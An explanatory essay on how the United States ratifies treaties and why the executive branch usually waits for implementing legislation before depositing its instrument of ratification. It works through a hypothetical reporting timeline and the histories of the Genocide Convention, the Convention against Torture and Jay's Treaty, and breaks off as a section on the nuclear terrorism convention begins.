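# When the United States Ratifies a Treaty Before or After Passing the Law to Carry It Out

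## The steps by which a treaty comes to bind the United States

Under the Constitution, the President makes treaties with the advice and consent of the Senate, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The House of Representatives has no vote. Many treaties, however, require steps that only a statute can take, such as creating a new crime or making companies hand over records, and a statute must pass both chambers. The two decisions need different majorities and happen on different timetables, so the United States can owe a duty to other countries before any official has the legal power to perform it. Lawyers can call this period an implementation gap, a term that also covers a lasting shortfall in the statute. The executive branch usually avoids the gap by delaying the last formal step of ratification until Congress has passed the law that carries out the treaty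 (the implementing legislation). It has not always waited, and the problem arises again with each proposed treaty that would regulate private industry, including any treaty on artificial intelligence.

In international law, a treaty is any binding written agreement between states, but in American law the word usually means an agreement that the President submits to the Senate. Garcia (2015) notes in *International Law and Agreements* that the great majority of the United States' international agreements are instead executive agreements, which the executive branch concludes without the Senate's consent. The steps below apply to treaties in the American sense.

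### From negotiation to the Senate's vote

The President controls the opening stage. He chooses the negotiators, gives them instructions and issues "full powers", the document that authorizes them to represent the country. Members of Congress sometimes advise the delegation or attend as observers, according to *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study that the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service wrote for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Once the negotiators agree on a text, the President decides whether the United States will sign it.

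Signing a treaty seldom binds the United States to it. Signature was binding when monarchs ruled most of the Western world, because a king could commit his state alone and the only doubt was whether his agent had acted with authority. *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (Bradley, 2007) explains that in modern practice, signing a multilateral treaty shows at most that the executive finds the terms satisfactory, and a country that has signed has no duty to ratify. A treaty can still provide that signature is binding, but states that need a legislature's approval have good reason to keep signature and ratification separate.

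Signing a treaty does create one duty. Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general code on how states make and keep treaties, requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Lawyers disagree about how much this forbids. Some commentators hold that a signatory must respect the treaty's core provisions, or even all of them. Bradley argues from the drafting history that the article forbids only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or benefit from it, after ratification. On this narrow reading, a country that signs a treaty requiring it to hand over certain machines may not destroy them, but it need not yet file reports or change its laws. Bradley also argues that if signature carried broad duties,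 the President could impose them alone, although the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The narrow reading fits better with a system that separates signature from ratification, and under it a country does not breach the article at this stage by failing to pass a statute.

A President can also end the Article 18 duty by giving notice that the United States does not intend to ratify the treaty. The Bush administration gave the United Nations Secretary-General such notice in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a step that came to be called "unsigning".

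After a treaty is signed, the Secretary of State prepares an analysis of it, and the President sends the treaty to the Senate with a message asking for consent. No deadline applies. The Clinton administration signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 and never submitted it. Ratification can also take decades. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol against the use of poison gas in 1925 and ratified it in 1975. Bradley cites a compilation of more than 400 treaties that the country signed between 1776 and 1976 but did not ratify.

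In the Senate, every treaty goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, whatever its subject. The committee may report it to the full Senate, with or without a favorable recommendation, or take no action. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) notes that treaties, unlike bills, stay available from one two-year Congress to the next. If the committee has reported a treaty but the Senate has not finished considering it when a Congress ends, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again. If a Congress ends without passing the implementing bill, its sponsors must introduce a new one, even though the treaty is still pending.

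When a treaty reaches the floor, the Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, the text by which it gives consent. Senators can attach conditions to this resolution by simple majority, but the final vote needs two-thirds of those present. A reservation changes what the United States will owe and needs the other side's acceptance. An understanding interprets a provision. A declaration states the Senate's position on a matter the treaty raises. A proviso deals with American law or procedure and is not sent to the other countries. In practice the Senate uses these labels loosely, and the 2001 study advises that the President transmit to the other parties any condition that alters an international obligation, whatever the Senate called it. Senators have sometimes used a condition to ask the President to deposit the instrument of ratification only after the implementing statute is enacted.

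### Ratification, deposit and entry into force

Only the President can ratify a treaty, though news reports often say the Senate has "ratified" one. In *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, Rynearson, the lawyer who drafted treaty conditions for senators, calls the Senate's approval "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for ratification. After the vote, the President may ratify the treaty, renegotiate it, send it back to the Senate, or decline to ratify it because he dislikes a condition or for any other reason. The Constitution sets no deadline for his decision.

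If the President goes ahead with ratification, the Secretary of State prepares an instrument of ratification, which contains most or all of the Senate's resolution and carries the Great Seal. The President signs it, but signing does not yet bind the United States to the other countries. Under Article 16 of the Vienna Convention, an instrument establishes a state's consent to be bound only when the state exchanges it with the other party, deposits it with the depositary, or notifies the other states of it, if they have agreed on that method. The depositary is the office or government that keeps the treaty's records, often the United Nations. For a treaty between two countries, officials check that the two instruments are consistent and sign a protocol of exchange.

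Deposit and entry into force can fall on different days. The Vienna Convention calls a country that has consented to be bound a "contracting State," whether or not the treaty is in force, and a "party" once the treaty is in force for it. A new multilateral treaty usually enters into force only after a set number of countries have deposited their instruments. For a country that joins later, Article 24 makes the treaty effective on the date of its consent unless the treaty provides otherwise, and many treaties set a delay of weeks or months. During that delay, Article 18 again bars the contracting State from defeating the treaty's purpose, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed. After entry into force, the President issues a proclamation that publishes the text and gives legal notice of it within the United States.

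Deposit is therefore the last step whose timing the President controls. After that, the date the treaty binds the United States depends on the treaty's text and, for a new multilateral treaty, on how quickly other countries join. A House vote or a crowded Senate calendar does not change that date.

### International duty and domestic law

A treaty, as Rynearson puts it, "operates on two levels", international and domestic. It binds the United States toward other countries once the President deposits the instrument of ratification. It may take effect inside the United States at the same moment or only after Congress acts. Stopping its domestic effect does not end the country's obligation to the other parties.

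Under international law, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention makes every treaty in force binding on its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform, so a government cannot excuse a failure by saying that its legislature has not yet passed the necessary bill. The one narrow exception is Article 46, which lets a state contest its own consent if it gave that consent in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who can conclude treaties. That exception could matter if a President ratified a treaty without a Senate vote, but it does not help where the Senate has consented and only the statute is missing.

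The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention. It signed on 24 April 1970, and President Nixon sent the text to the Senate in November 1971, but the Senate has never given its consent. According to the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), the State Department nevertheless considers many of the provisions to be customary international law, which arises from the consistent practice of states acting from a sense of legal duty. The U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), which contains Nixon's message and the Secretary of State's report, is more specific about the rules that matter here. It describes Article 18 as widely recognized in customary law and Article 27 as a restatement of a long-standing customary principle. The Secretary added that the United States had for many years refused to accept other countries'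 domestic law as a reason for not honoring their treaties with it. It would therefore be awkward for the United States to offer the same reason in its own defense.

Article 27 leaves each country free to decide what rank a treaty has in its own courts, and the American delegation said so when it voted for the article. In the United States, a provision's rank depends on whether it is self-executing. The Supreme Court, in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), defined a self-executing treaty as one with "automatic domestic effect as federal law upon ratification". Courts can apply a self-executing provision as they would a statute. If a provision is not self-executing, existing domestic law controls until Congress acts, and Garcia observes that the United States may meanwhile be in default of its international obligations. Courts may still consult a treaty that is not self-executing, for instance to choose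 between two readings of an ambiguous statute.

The executive branch usually decides whether a treaty provision is self-executing. Courts decide less often, and the Senate sometimes does so by attaching a declaration that the treaty is not self-executing. Some scholars think such declarations conflict with the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes treaties the supreme law of the land. Their opponents reply that the clause also makes statutes supreme law, yet lawmakers may limit a statute's domestic reach, so the Senate and the President may limit a treaty's reach too. Courts have generally given the declarations effect, and it is reasonable to plan a ratification on the assumption that they will continue to.

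Some treaties need a statute because of what they demand. American courts do not convict people of federal crimes under a treaty alone, so a promise to punish some act requires a criminal law. Money can leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, which must pass both chambers of Congress. Officials generally need a statute to make a private company file reports, open its buildings to foreign inspectors or stop making a product. Other treaties need a statute because their text shows that the parties expected each country to legislate, or because the Senate made legislation a condition of its consent. A treaty may need a statute for several of these reasons, and may also contain provisions that work without one.

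A treaty's domestic and international effects can also end at different times. If a self-executing treaty conflicts with a federal statute, American courts follow whichever is later, so Congress can override a treaty in domestic law years after ratification by passing a conflicting statute. The international obligations may still remain in force, according to a legal memorandum on the Medical and Public Health Law Site.

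### A worked example

A hypothetical multilateral treaty covers factories that make a certain industrial product and is already in force among other countries. It binds each new party 30 days after that party deposits its instrument. Within another 30 days, the party must send the treaty's inspection body a data declaration listing every such factory and its annual output. In the United States, private companies own the factories, and no existing law requires them to disclose their output. After the Senate consents, the President deposits the instrument on 1 March, expecting Congress to pass a statute requiring disclosure soon. Congress does not pass it until December, and the President signs it on the 10th. The statute gives the companies 30 days to report.

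| Date | Toward the other parties | Inside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Deposit; the United States becomes a contracting state | No change in the law |
| 31 March | Entry into force; the United States becomes a party | No change in the law |
| 30 April | Last day for the data declaration | Officials cannot compel the companies to supply figures |
| 1 May | Breach of the reporting duty begins | No change in the law |
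| 10 December | Breach continues | The statute becomes law |
| 9 January | The United States sends the declaration, 254 days late | Last day for the companies to report |

The breach begins on 1 May. On 1 March the treaty does not yet bind the United States, and on 31 March it still allows 30 more days to do what the reporting article requires. A declaration that arrives at any time on 30 April is on time.

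The date a breach begins depends on the duty. Suppose another article obliges each party to admit inspectors to any factory from the day the treaty enters into force. If inspectors ask to enter a plant on 31 March, the owner refuses, and officials have no power to overrule him, the breach of that article begins that day, a month before the reporting deadline. Ratifying one treaty can therefore lead to several breaches that begin on different dates, and finding those dates requires reading the treaty article by article.

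The executive branch could soften some of this on its own by declaring the factories the government owns or asking companies to volunteer their figures. If every company agreed, the declaration would be complete and the United States would have kept its promise without a statute. A single refusal would leave a gap that the government could not fill before 10 December. The breach continues after the President signs the new statute, because the companies still have to report and an agency has to assemble what they send. The declaration of 9 January performs the duty, but it does not make the earlier breach lawful, and the other parties may have remedies for it.

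If the President had waited until 10 December to deposit the instrument, the treaty would have entered into force for the United States on 9 January, the companies' reporting deadline, and the declaration would have been due on 8 February.

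## How ratification is held back until the statute passes

The executive branch avoids a breach like the one in the example by getting the statute passed before ratifying. Before the Senate sees the treaty, government lawyers compare each duty in it with existing law. Sometimes a treaty requires nothing of domestic law. The United States ratified the START treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, without a statute because it dealt with the government's own arsenal. In other cases, existing law already covers what the treaty requires. The George W. Bush administration concluded this about the United Nations Convention against Corruption (2003), since bribery and embezzlement by officials were already crimes. When the lawyers find a duty that existing law does not cover, the administration needs a bill.

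The President's message to the Senate and the Secretary of State's accompanying report set out what the lawyers found. Since the *Medellín* decision of 2008, the State Department and the Foreign Relations Committee have taken care to state whether each treaty needs new legislation. The administration often sends a draft bill along with the treaty. Experts in the agency concerned write the bill, the White House budget office coordinates it with other agencies, and the State Department's treaty lawyers review it. No single office oversees all such bills, so the bill for a patent treaty looks much like other patent bills, and the bill for a treaty about crime amends the criminal code.

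From this point, the Foreign Relations Committee handles the treaty, while the bill goes to whichever House and Senate committees cover its subject, usually the Judiciary Committees if it creates a crime. The Senate may consent to the treaty years before either chamber votes on the bill. Meanwhile, the executive branch keeps the instrument of ratification in Washington and deposits it after the President has signed the bill.

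The Foreign Relations Committee often records this plan in its report on the treaty. When it recommended the Patent Law Treaty of 2000, which standardizes the formalities of patent applications, the committee expected the executive branch to hold back the instrument of ratification until Congress had finished the legislation. The committee explained that this would ensure the country could comply. It listed the changes that patent law needed, such as new rules on filing dates and missed deadlines, and noted that the Department of Commerce had already sent Congress a draft bill. Congress passed the statute in 2012, and the United States ratified the treaty in 2013.

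### Legal status and history of the practice

The Constitution does not require this order. The President can deposit the instrument of ratification the day after the Senate votes, even if no bill exists. President Clinton ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, before Congress had passed its statute.

The Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law (1986), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, listed three situations in which a treaty needs a statute: the treaty calls for one, the Senate or Congress insists on one, or the Constitution requires one. None of these rules determines whether the statute or the ratification must come first. Lawyers also disagree about how many treaties the Constitution requires a statute for. Spending money is the clearest case, and the Restatement suggested others, such as creating a crime or imposing a tax. But it conceded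 in a note that it had no definitive authority for the claim that some subjects always need a statute.

The idea of waiting is much older than the Restatement. Before the negotiations that led to the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, President Jefferson consulted the House, which would have to approve the money. A century later, the treaty scholar Samuel Crandall argued against giving the House so large a part in treaty-making. But he accepted that if a treaty did depend on the House, "its action should precede the final ratification". He reasoned that neither country could safely start carrying out a treaty that an independent legislature might still defeat.

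Crandall's complaint about the House still applies. If the executive branch always waits for a statute, a majority of the House can keep the United States out of a treaty by doing nothing, although the Constitution gives the House no vote on treaties. The Restatement praised self-executing treaties partly for this reason, since they avoid delay, leave the House out and spare the Senate a second vote. Defenders of waiting answer that it does not delay compliance. If Congress takes four years to pass the statute, the United States starts to comply after four years in either case, and early ratification adds four years of breach. This answer assumes that Congress would not move faster once the country was bound.

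Two aviation treaties from the 1970s support that assumption. The United States ratified a convention on aircraft hijacking in 1971, but Congress did not complete the legislation for it until 1974. The United States ratified a convention on aircraft sabotage in 1972, and Congress did not complete that legislation until October 1984. Two treaties prove little about Congress in general, but in both cases Congress did not act promptly even though the country already had an international duty.

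The same treaties show that the practice was not yet settled in the early 1970s. In 1976 the executive branch did wait, ratifying a convention on attacks against diplomats less than three weeks after Congress passed the statute. The clearest turning point came with two conventions that the Senate approved together in July 1981, one on hostage-taking and the other on the protection of nuclear material. Both required new federal crimes. Congress passed the nuclear statute in October 1982 and the hostage statute in October 1984, and in each case the United States deposited its instrument of ratification eight weeks later. The hostage statute was part of a large act that also carried out the aircraft sabotage treaty, which the United States had joined twelve years earlier.

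By the mid-1980s, when a treaty required the United States to create a new crime, the executive branch routinely waited for the statute to pass before ratifying. It has since done the same for treaties on patents, trademarks, child abduction and fisheries. A President can still ratify first when he has a strong enough reason to join a treaty by a certain date, as happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

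### The forms a commitment to wait can take

The weakest commitment is for the executive branch to tell the Senate that it will wait for the statute before ratifying. This assurance may appear in the Secretary of State's report or in testimony, and the committee may repeat it as an expectation, as it did for the Patent Law Treaty. The assurance has no legal force, so a later administration could drop it, though that would cause a quarrel with the committee that handles all its other treaties.

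The Senate can put the promise into its resolution of ratification, as a declaration that the United States will not deposit the instrument before the statute passes. This has more force, because the President may ratify only on the terms the Senate consented to. A President who deposited early would exceed his authority under American law, but the deposit would probably still bind the country internationally. The exception in Article 46 of the Vienna Convention for manifest violations would be hard to use, because few foreign governments study the conditions in a Senate resolution.

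Both chambers of Congress can also pass a statute that sets a condition on the President's last step. Congress has done this for trade agreements that it approves by ordinary legislation. The 1993 statute for the North American Free Trade Agreement allowed the President to exchange the final notes with Canada or Mexico only after he determined that the other country had made the necessary changes to its laws. Congress could try this with a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate has approved, for example by forbidding the President to deposit the instrument of ratification until an agency has issued its regulations. A President might object that such a law intrudes on his power to ratify.

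A contingent effective date delays the statute without restricting when the President may ratify. Congress passes the law before ratification but provides that it takes effect only when the treaty enters into force for the United States. The hostage-taking statute took effect on the later of the day it was enacted and the day the United States became a party to the convention. Congress enacted it on 12 October 1984, the United States deposited its instrument of ratification on 7 December, and the convention and the new crime both took effect for the country on 6 January 1985. The "later of" wording also works if the President ratifies early, because the statute then takes effect as soon as it is enacted.

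Such a clause protects Americans from bearing a treaty's burdens before the country receives its benefits. Without it, a company might have to open its files under a treaty that the President then decides not to ratify. The clause does not by itself prevent an implementation gap, because a President can still deposit the instrument of ratification while the bill is stuck in committee.

It can also leave too little time to prepare. In the earlier example, if the President waits until 10 December to deposit the instrument and the statute takes effect on enactment, the government has the companies' figures 30 days before the data declaration is due. If the statute takes effect only with the treaty, the companies' 30 days to report run from 9 January to 8 February, and the government has to assemble the declaration on the day it is due.

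Congress can solve this by giving different parts of a statute different effective dates. In the Intercountry Adoption Act of 2000, which carries out a Hague convention on adoptions between countries, Congress put the sections on accrediting adoption agencies into effect at once so that officials could start building the system. It postponed most of the rest until the convention entered into force for the United States. The statute for a treaty with an early reporting deadline needs the same division, with the powers to write rules and collect data taking effect first.

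### The Genocide Convention

The Senate's declaration on the Genocide Convention worked, though the whole process took almost forty years. The United States signed the treaty on 11 December 1948, two days after the United Nations General Assembly adopted it, and President Truman sent it to the Senate in June 1949. Article V requires the parties to pass the laws needed to carry out the treaty and, in particular, to provide effective penalties for genocide.

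According to *Genocide Convention* (Bite, 1985), a briefing written for Congress, members of an American Bar Association committee argued at hearings in 1950 that the treaty would make domestic criminal law without the usual legislative process and would take power from the states. Its supporters replied that the treaty was not self-executing, so genocide would become a federal crime only when Congress amended the criminal code. A subcommittee recommended consent, but the full committee did not, and the Senate did not act on the treaty for the rest of the decade.

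President Nixon revived the Genocide Convention in 1970. The Foreign Relations Committee soon recommended consent with three understandings and a declaration that the United States would not deposit its instrument until Congress had enacted the legislation required by Article V. The executive branch supported all four conditions. JTA's *Mrs. Hauser Predicts Senate Ratification of Genocide Treaty This Year*, a news agency report from the early 1970s, mentioned that the administration had proposed a law defining genocide as a federal crime. The committee included a draft bill in its 1973 report. The declaration and the draft bill did not win over the treaty's opponents. When the Senate debated the treaty in early 1974, supporters tried twice to end the debate, but the votes of 55 to 36 and 55 to 38 fell short of two-thirds.

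President Reagan endorsed the treaty in September 1984. Most of the remaining argument concerned Article IX, which lets other parties bring disputes about genocide before the International Court of Justice. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing published as *Crime of Genocide* (1985), the committee's chairman, Richard Lugar, asked for a reservation to that article. He argued that the reservation would leave questions about the treaty's vague terms to Congress, "which must pass legislation to implement the convention", and to the federal courts. He was treating the statute as a second chance to decide what the treaty meant for Americans. On 21 May 1985 the committee accepted Lugar's reservation and three other new conditions by 9 votes to 8. On the same day, according to Bite, the House passed a resolution promising to act quickly on the implementing bill.

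The Senate consented to the Genocide Convention by 83 votes to 11 on 19 February 1986. dwkcommentaries' *United States Ratification of the Genocide Convention*, an article on a legal blog, records that the final resolution kept the declaration on deposit, along with two reservations and five understandings. JTA's *Proxmire Honored for His Fight to Ratify the Genocide Treaty* reported that Senator Jesse Helms had pressed for the extra conditions but still voted against the treaty. It also reported that William Proxmire, the Wisconsin senator who had led the campaign for the treaty, stressed that Congress had yet to pass the implementing law.

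That took until the autumn of 1988, despite the House's promise. The House passed a bill on 25 April 1988. JTA's *Battle to Implement Genocide Law Coming to a Head in Congress* quoted an official of B'nai B'rith, a Jewish organization, who warned that senators who had opposed the treaty might filibuster the bill. Although 83 senators had voted for the treaty, its opponents had a new opportunity to delay the statute. The Senate passed its version on 14 October with some technical changes, one of which named the law after Proxmire, who was about to retire. JTA's *Bill Making Genocide a Crime Must Clear One Last Hurdle* explained that these changes required another vote in the House. The House held that vote on 19 October, and Reagan signed the bill on 4 November.

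The United States deposited its instrument of ratification on 25 November 1988, 21 days after the President signed the statute. Under the convention, a ratification takes effect on the ninetieth day after deposit, so the treaty became binding on the country on 23 February 1989. The statute's effective date did not depend on the treaty's, so genocide was a federal crime for 111 days before the convention required the United States to punish it.

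On 19 February 1986 the Senate only consented to ratification of the Genocide Convention, but many accounts give the impression that ratification itself came before the statute. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Promise of a World without Genocide* says the Senate "ratified" the convention that day, and the JTA reports use the same word. Taken literally, that would mean the treaty bound the United States for more than two and a half years without a statute. The Senate's declaration required the statute to come before ratification. JTA's *Congress Expected to Approve Genocide Bill Next Week* claims that the convention itself requires legislation before a ratification counts as official, but Article V requires only that parties legislate. An editors' note to Hill's *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Hill)*, a 1984 paper that favored ratification, dates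 the statute to November 1986, two years too early.

The declaration spared the United States a period of failing to meet its treaty obligations. If Reagan had deposited the instrument on 20 February 1986, the day after the Senate's vote, the treaty would have bound the country from 21 May 1986. Other parties could then have complained for almost two and a half years that it had not passed the law required by Article V. The United States might have answered that Article V sets no deadline and that murder was already a crime in every state, but it would have had no law against genocide.

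### How far the genocide statute carries out the treaty

The U.S. Congress's *Genocide Convention Implementation Act of 1987 (the Proxmire Act)* (1988) made it a crime to commit any of the five kinds of acts listed in the convention, such as killing members of a group or forcibly transferring its children, with the specific intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Killing carried life imprisonment and the other acts up to twenty years. The statute is narrower than the treaty in several places. It covers "serious mental harm" only when drugs, torture or similar techniques permanently impair the victims' mental faculties. It punishes direct and public incitement, which the convention bans, only when the speech urges imminent action and is substantially likely to cause it. This limit reflects the First Amendment's protection of speech.

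The largest difference is how much of a group the offender must intend to destroy. The convention refers to intent to destroy a group "in whole or in part", and one of the Senate's understandings read "part" as a substantial part. International courts have since read it the same way, so the word "substantial" changes little. The statute, however, defines a substantial part as one so large that losing it would destroy the group as a viable entity within its nation. That test could be hard to meet. At Srebrenica in 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed up to 8,000 Muslim men and boys, and international courts judged the killings to be genocide. But the Muslims of Srebrenica were a small share of Bosnia's Muslim population, and a defense lawyer in an American court could argue that losing them would not have destroyed the group as a viable entity in Bosnia.

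Diane Orentlicher, a professor of international law, assessed the Proxmire Act in testimony printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Genocide and the Rule of Law* (2008). She concluded that the act, read together with general federal law on conspiracy and complicity, mostly met the treaty's explicit duties on punishment. It went further than the treaty on jurisdiction. Article VI explicitly requires prosecution only by the state where the genocide took place or by an international court, but the act also covered American nationals who commit genocide abroad. The act did not address the duty to prevent genocide, which the International Court of Justice had held in February 2007 to extend beyond a state's own borders.

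Orentlicher's main criticism was that the act did not cover foreigners who committed genocide abroad and then moved to the United States, though the treaty did not require the United States to prosecute them. Prosecutors could charge them with lying to immigration officials or seek to deport them. She described a recent trial of a man who had served in a unit connected to Srebrenica, in which the judge repeatedly told the jury that the case was about immigration violations. Deportation often did not lead to a genocide trial either. In Rwanda, for example, only 11 lawyers reportedly survived the 1994 genocide, and the country at one point held some 130,000 suspects.

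Congress closed this gap with the Genocide Accountability Act, which became law on 21 December 2007. The act extended federal jurisdiction to permanent residents, stateless people living in the United States, and anyone brought into or found in the country after the crime (U.S. Congress, 2007). In the House debate, John Conyers said that the Justice Department had identified participants in the Rwandan and Bosnian genocides who had entered the country under false pretenses (*Genocide Accountability Act of 2007*, Congressional Record, 2007). It was less certain that prosecutors could use the new law against them, because a Justice Department witness had suggested that applying it to past crimes might violate the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws. Howard Berman, a sponsor of the House bill, answered that it changed only the procedure for bringing charges, since genocide had long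 been a crime and the penalty stayed the same. His reply is open to question, because a foreigner who killed in Rwanda in 1994 had committed no offense under the American statute as it then stood.

Congress amended the genocide chapter again in 2009. The notes in *United States Code · Title 18* show that it removed the jurisdictional requirement from the definition of the crime. It also added an express offense of conspiracy, which the treaty had always required parties to punish. Waiting for a statute had kept the United States out of default in 1988, but Congress was still amending that statute 21 years later.

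### The Convention against Torture

The executive branch also waited for a statute, though a very short one, before ratifying the 1984 Convention against Torture. The Reagan administration told the Senate that federal and state laws on assault, murder and abuse of official power already made torture illegal within the United States. The one gap it found was that American prosecutors could not charge a foreigner for torture committed abroad. Article 5 requires a party to be able to prosecute a suspected torturer who is present in its territory, wherever the torture took place, unless it extradites him.

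The Senate consented to the Convention Against Torture in October 1990 and declared that Articles 1 to 16, the treaty's main duties, were not self-executing. Its resolution did not tell the President to wait for a statute, so the executive branch was following its own practice when it delayed ratification. Reagan had sent the treaty to the Senate, George H. W. Bush was President when it consented, and the United States had still not deposited its instrument of ratification when Clinton took office. Congress passed the statute on 30 April 1994, and the United States deposited the instrument on 21 October. The statute's effective date was tied to the treaty's, and both took effect for the United States on 20 November 1994.

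The resulting crime applies only to torture outside the United States. The offender must be an American national or be present in the United States, whatever the victim's nationality. As with genocide, the Senate's conditions shaped the crime. The Senate had attached an understanding that mental torture means prolonged mental harm from certain listed causes, such as a threat of imminent death, and Congress copied that definition into the statute. Prosecutors brought the first indictment in December 2006, twelve years after the statute took effect.

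From 1994 to 2007, prosecutors could charge a foreigner who had settled in the United States with torture committed abroad, but not with genocide committed abroad. Orentlicher told the House Judiciary Committee that this was remarkable. The two statutes differed because the torture convention explicitly required jurisdiction over such people and the older genocide convention did not. In both cases, Congress had stayed close to the minimum it thought the treaty required.

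The Committee against Torture, the panel of experts that reviews how parties carry out the convention, thinks the United States did less than the convention requires. Article 4 requires each party to make all acts of torture offenses under its criminal law. When the committee first reviewed the United States, in 2000, it objected that the country had no federal crime of torture consistent with the treaty's definition. It raised the matter again in 2006 and 2014. The committee argues more generally that a separate offense of torture reflects how grave the act is, and that relying on other offenses can let torturers escape punishment.

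The American government replies that every act covered by the treaty's definition is already a crime under federal or state law, and that Article 4 does not require a separate offense named "torture". The wording of Article 4 partly supports this reply, which is convincing for beatings and other physical abuse because they are crimes in every state. The reply is weaker for mental torture. Article 4 also requires penalties that reflect how serious the act is, but an official who stages a mock execution without touching the prisoner may have committed an offense with a much lighter penalty, or one that varies from state to state.

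Waiting for the statute did not resolve this disagreement, because the executive branch decided before the Senate's vote which laws were missing and then waited only for those. If its lawyers were wrong about domestic torture, the United States has been in partial breach since the treaty entered into force for it, even though the executive branch followed the practice exactly.

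## Getting the statute through Congress, the agencies and the states

Once the executive branch decides to wait for a statute, when the United States joins a treaty depends on Congress, and sometimes on federal agencies and state legislatures too. The wait can be short, as in 2018, when Congress passed the statute for a copyright treaty about three months after the Senate consented to the treaty. But it can also go on indefinitely. The Senate consented to the Basel Convention, which controls international shipments of hazardous waste, in August 1992, and the United States has still not ratified it because Congress has never passed the statute.

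### Why a bill can take longer than the Senate's consent

In principle, the bill is easier to pass than the treaty, since it needs a simple majority in each chamber instead of two-thirds of the Senate. But both chambers must pass it in identical words, and even technical changes in one send it back to the other, as happened to the genocide bill in October 1988. In the Senate, most minor bills pass by unanimous consent. A single senator can stop one by placing a "hold", a notice to party leaders that he would object, and overcoming the objection can take days of debate and 60 votes. A senator can also place a hold on a treaty, so the bill gives him a second chance to block its implementation. Within a year of the attacks of September 2001, a Democratic senator complained in a speech printed in the Congressional Record that an anonymous Republican hold was blocking the bill for two conventions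 on terrorist bombings and terrorist financing, though few members of Congress opposed either treaty. The hold did not last, and both conventions took effect for the United States in July 2002.

A bill to carry out a treaty goes to the committees that cover its subject. A bill on child support goes to the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, and a bill on waste goes to the committees for energy and the environment. In the House, the Speaker can refer one bill to several committees, and any of them can hold it up. The senators who studied the treaty and argued for it may not sit on the committee that has the bill, and that committee's members may care more about criminal procedure or welfare policy than about the treaty.

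Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, but treaties do not. Spring and Schaefer (1999) complained about this difference in *Clearing Out the Bulging Treaty In-Box*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation. They counted more than 50 signed treaties waiting in the Senate in October 1998, and proposed that the Senate automatically return any treaty it had not approved after three Congresses. A 2006 list, the U.S. Senate's *Treaties*, still began with a labor convention that had reached the Senate in August 1949. The lack of a deadline helps a treaty's supporters, as the Senate's consent does not expire either. But if their implementing bill expires, it needs new committee and floor votes in the next Congress, often with different members in charge.

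### The House's claim to judge for itself

In 1796, the House first claimed a right to decide whether to carry out a treaty, during a dispute over Jay's Treaty with Great Britain. The treaty dealt with disagreements left over from the Revolution. Britain agreed to leave its forts on American soil, and both countries agreed to set up commissions on debts and shipping losses, which would cost money. The Library of Congress' *Jay's Treaty* records that the Senate approved it by 20 votes to 10 on 24 June 1795. The two governments exchanged ratifications that October, so the treaty already bound the United States when the House debated funding it the following spring.

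According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Jay Treaty*, the treaty's opponents in the House, the party of Jefferson and Madison, planned to ask President Washington for the papers on the negotiations and to vote down the treaty's funding. Washington refused to hand over the papers. His *Message to the House of Representatives Regarding Documents Relative to the Jay Treaty*, available from the American Presidency Project, addressed both the request and the principle some members had used to defend it. He argued that a treaty made by the President and the Senate was valid without the House's assent.

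The House replied with two resolutions in April 1796. It conceded that it had no part in making treaties, but when a treaty needed a law to carry it out, the House claimed the right and duty to consider whether passing that law was wise. In his *Speech in Congress on the Jay Treaty*, Madison defended the resolutions as moderate because they only asserted the House's rights.

Supporters of the treaty thought this claim made no sense once the United States had committed itself. The Gazette of the United States, a Philadelphia newspaper, reported a speech by one of them in May 1796. He compared the money to a debt under a contract and said he could not understand how refusing to pay could cancel the contract. On this view, the House still had to vote on the money but had no right to refuse it.

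In *Treaty-Making Power*, a speech of 15 April 1796, Madison gave three possible reasons for voting to carry out the treaty. Congress might be under a "constitutional necessity" to pass the laws, whatever the treaty's merits. The treaty might be good. Or it might be bad, but outside circumstances might make it better to carry it out. The House's resolutions, he said, had already ruled out the first reason, so members had to judge the treaty itself. On 30 April the House approved the money by 51 votes to 48. It did so without conceding that it was obliged to, and both sides could claim to have won the constitutional argument.

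The same dispute arose again when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. American officials took possession in October 1867, but the House did not approve the $7.2 million until July 1868, after the payment was due. The House wanted the bill to assert that the purchase needed its consent, and the Senate objected. They settled on a preamble stating that the treaty could not take full effect without legislation by both chambers, which was true under either chamber's theory.

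The case for a duty is strongest after ratification, because another country has accepted the treaty in good faith and, under international law, the United States cannot use a House vote as an excuse for breaking it. Chief Justice John Marshall seemed to support the duty somewhat in *Foster v. Neilson*, an early Supreme Court case quoted by Garcia. He wrote that when a treaty is a promise to act, "the legislature must execute the contract" before courts can apply it. But "must" can mean only that courts have to wait. No court can order Congress to pass a law, and if the House had to approve whatever the President and Senate promised, the President and Senate could spend public money without the House's real consent. The House's claim better describes how the system works, even if a refusal would put the United States in the wrong toward the other country.

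The United States had already ratified Jay's Treaty when the House voted on the money to carry it out, so members who voted against the money were voting to default on the treaty. When the executive branch waits to ratify until the statute passes, members can oppose the bill without putting the country in breach.

### Nuclear terrorism: a dispute over what else to put in the bill

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism requires its parties to make it a crime to possess or use radioactive material with intent to kill, injure or do serious damage. It also requires them to extradite suspects or submit their cases for prosecution. The United States was the second country to sign it, after Russia, on 14 September 2005, the day it opened for signature.

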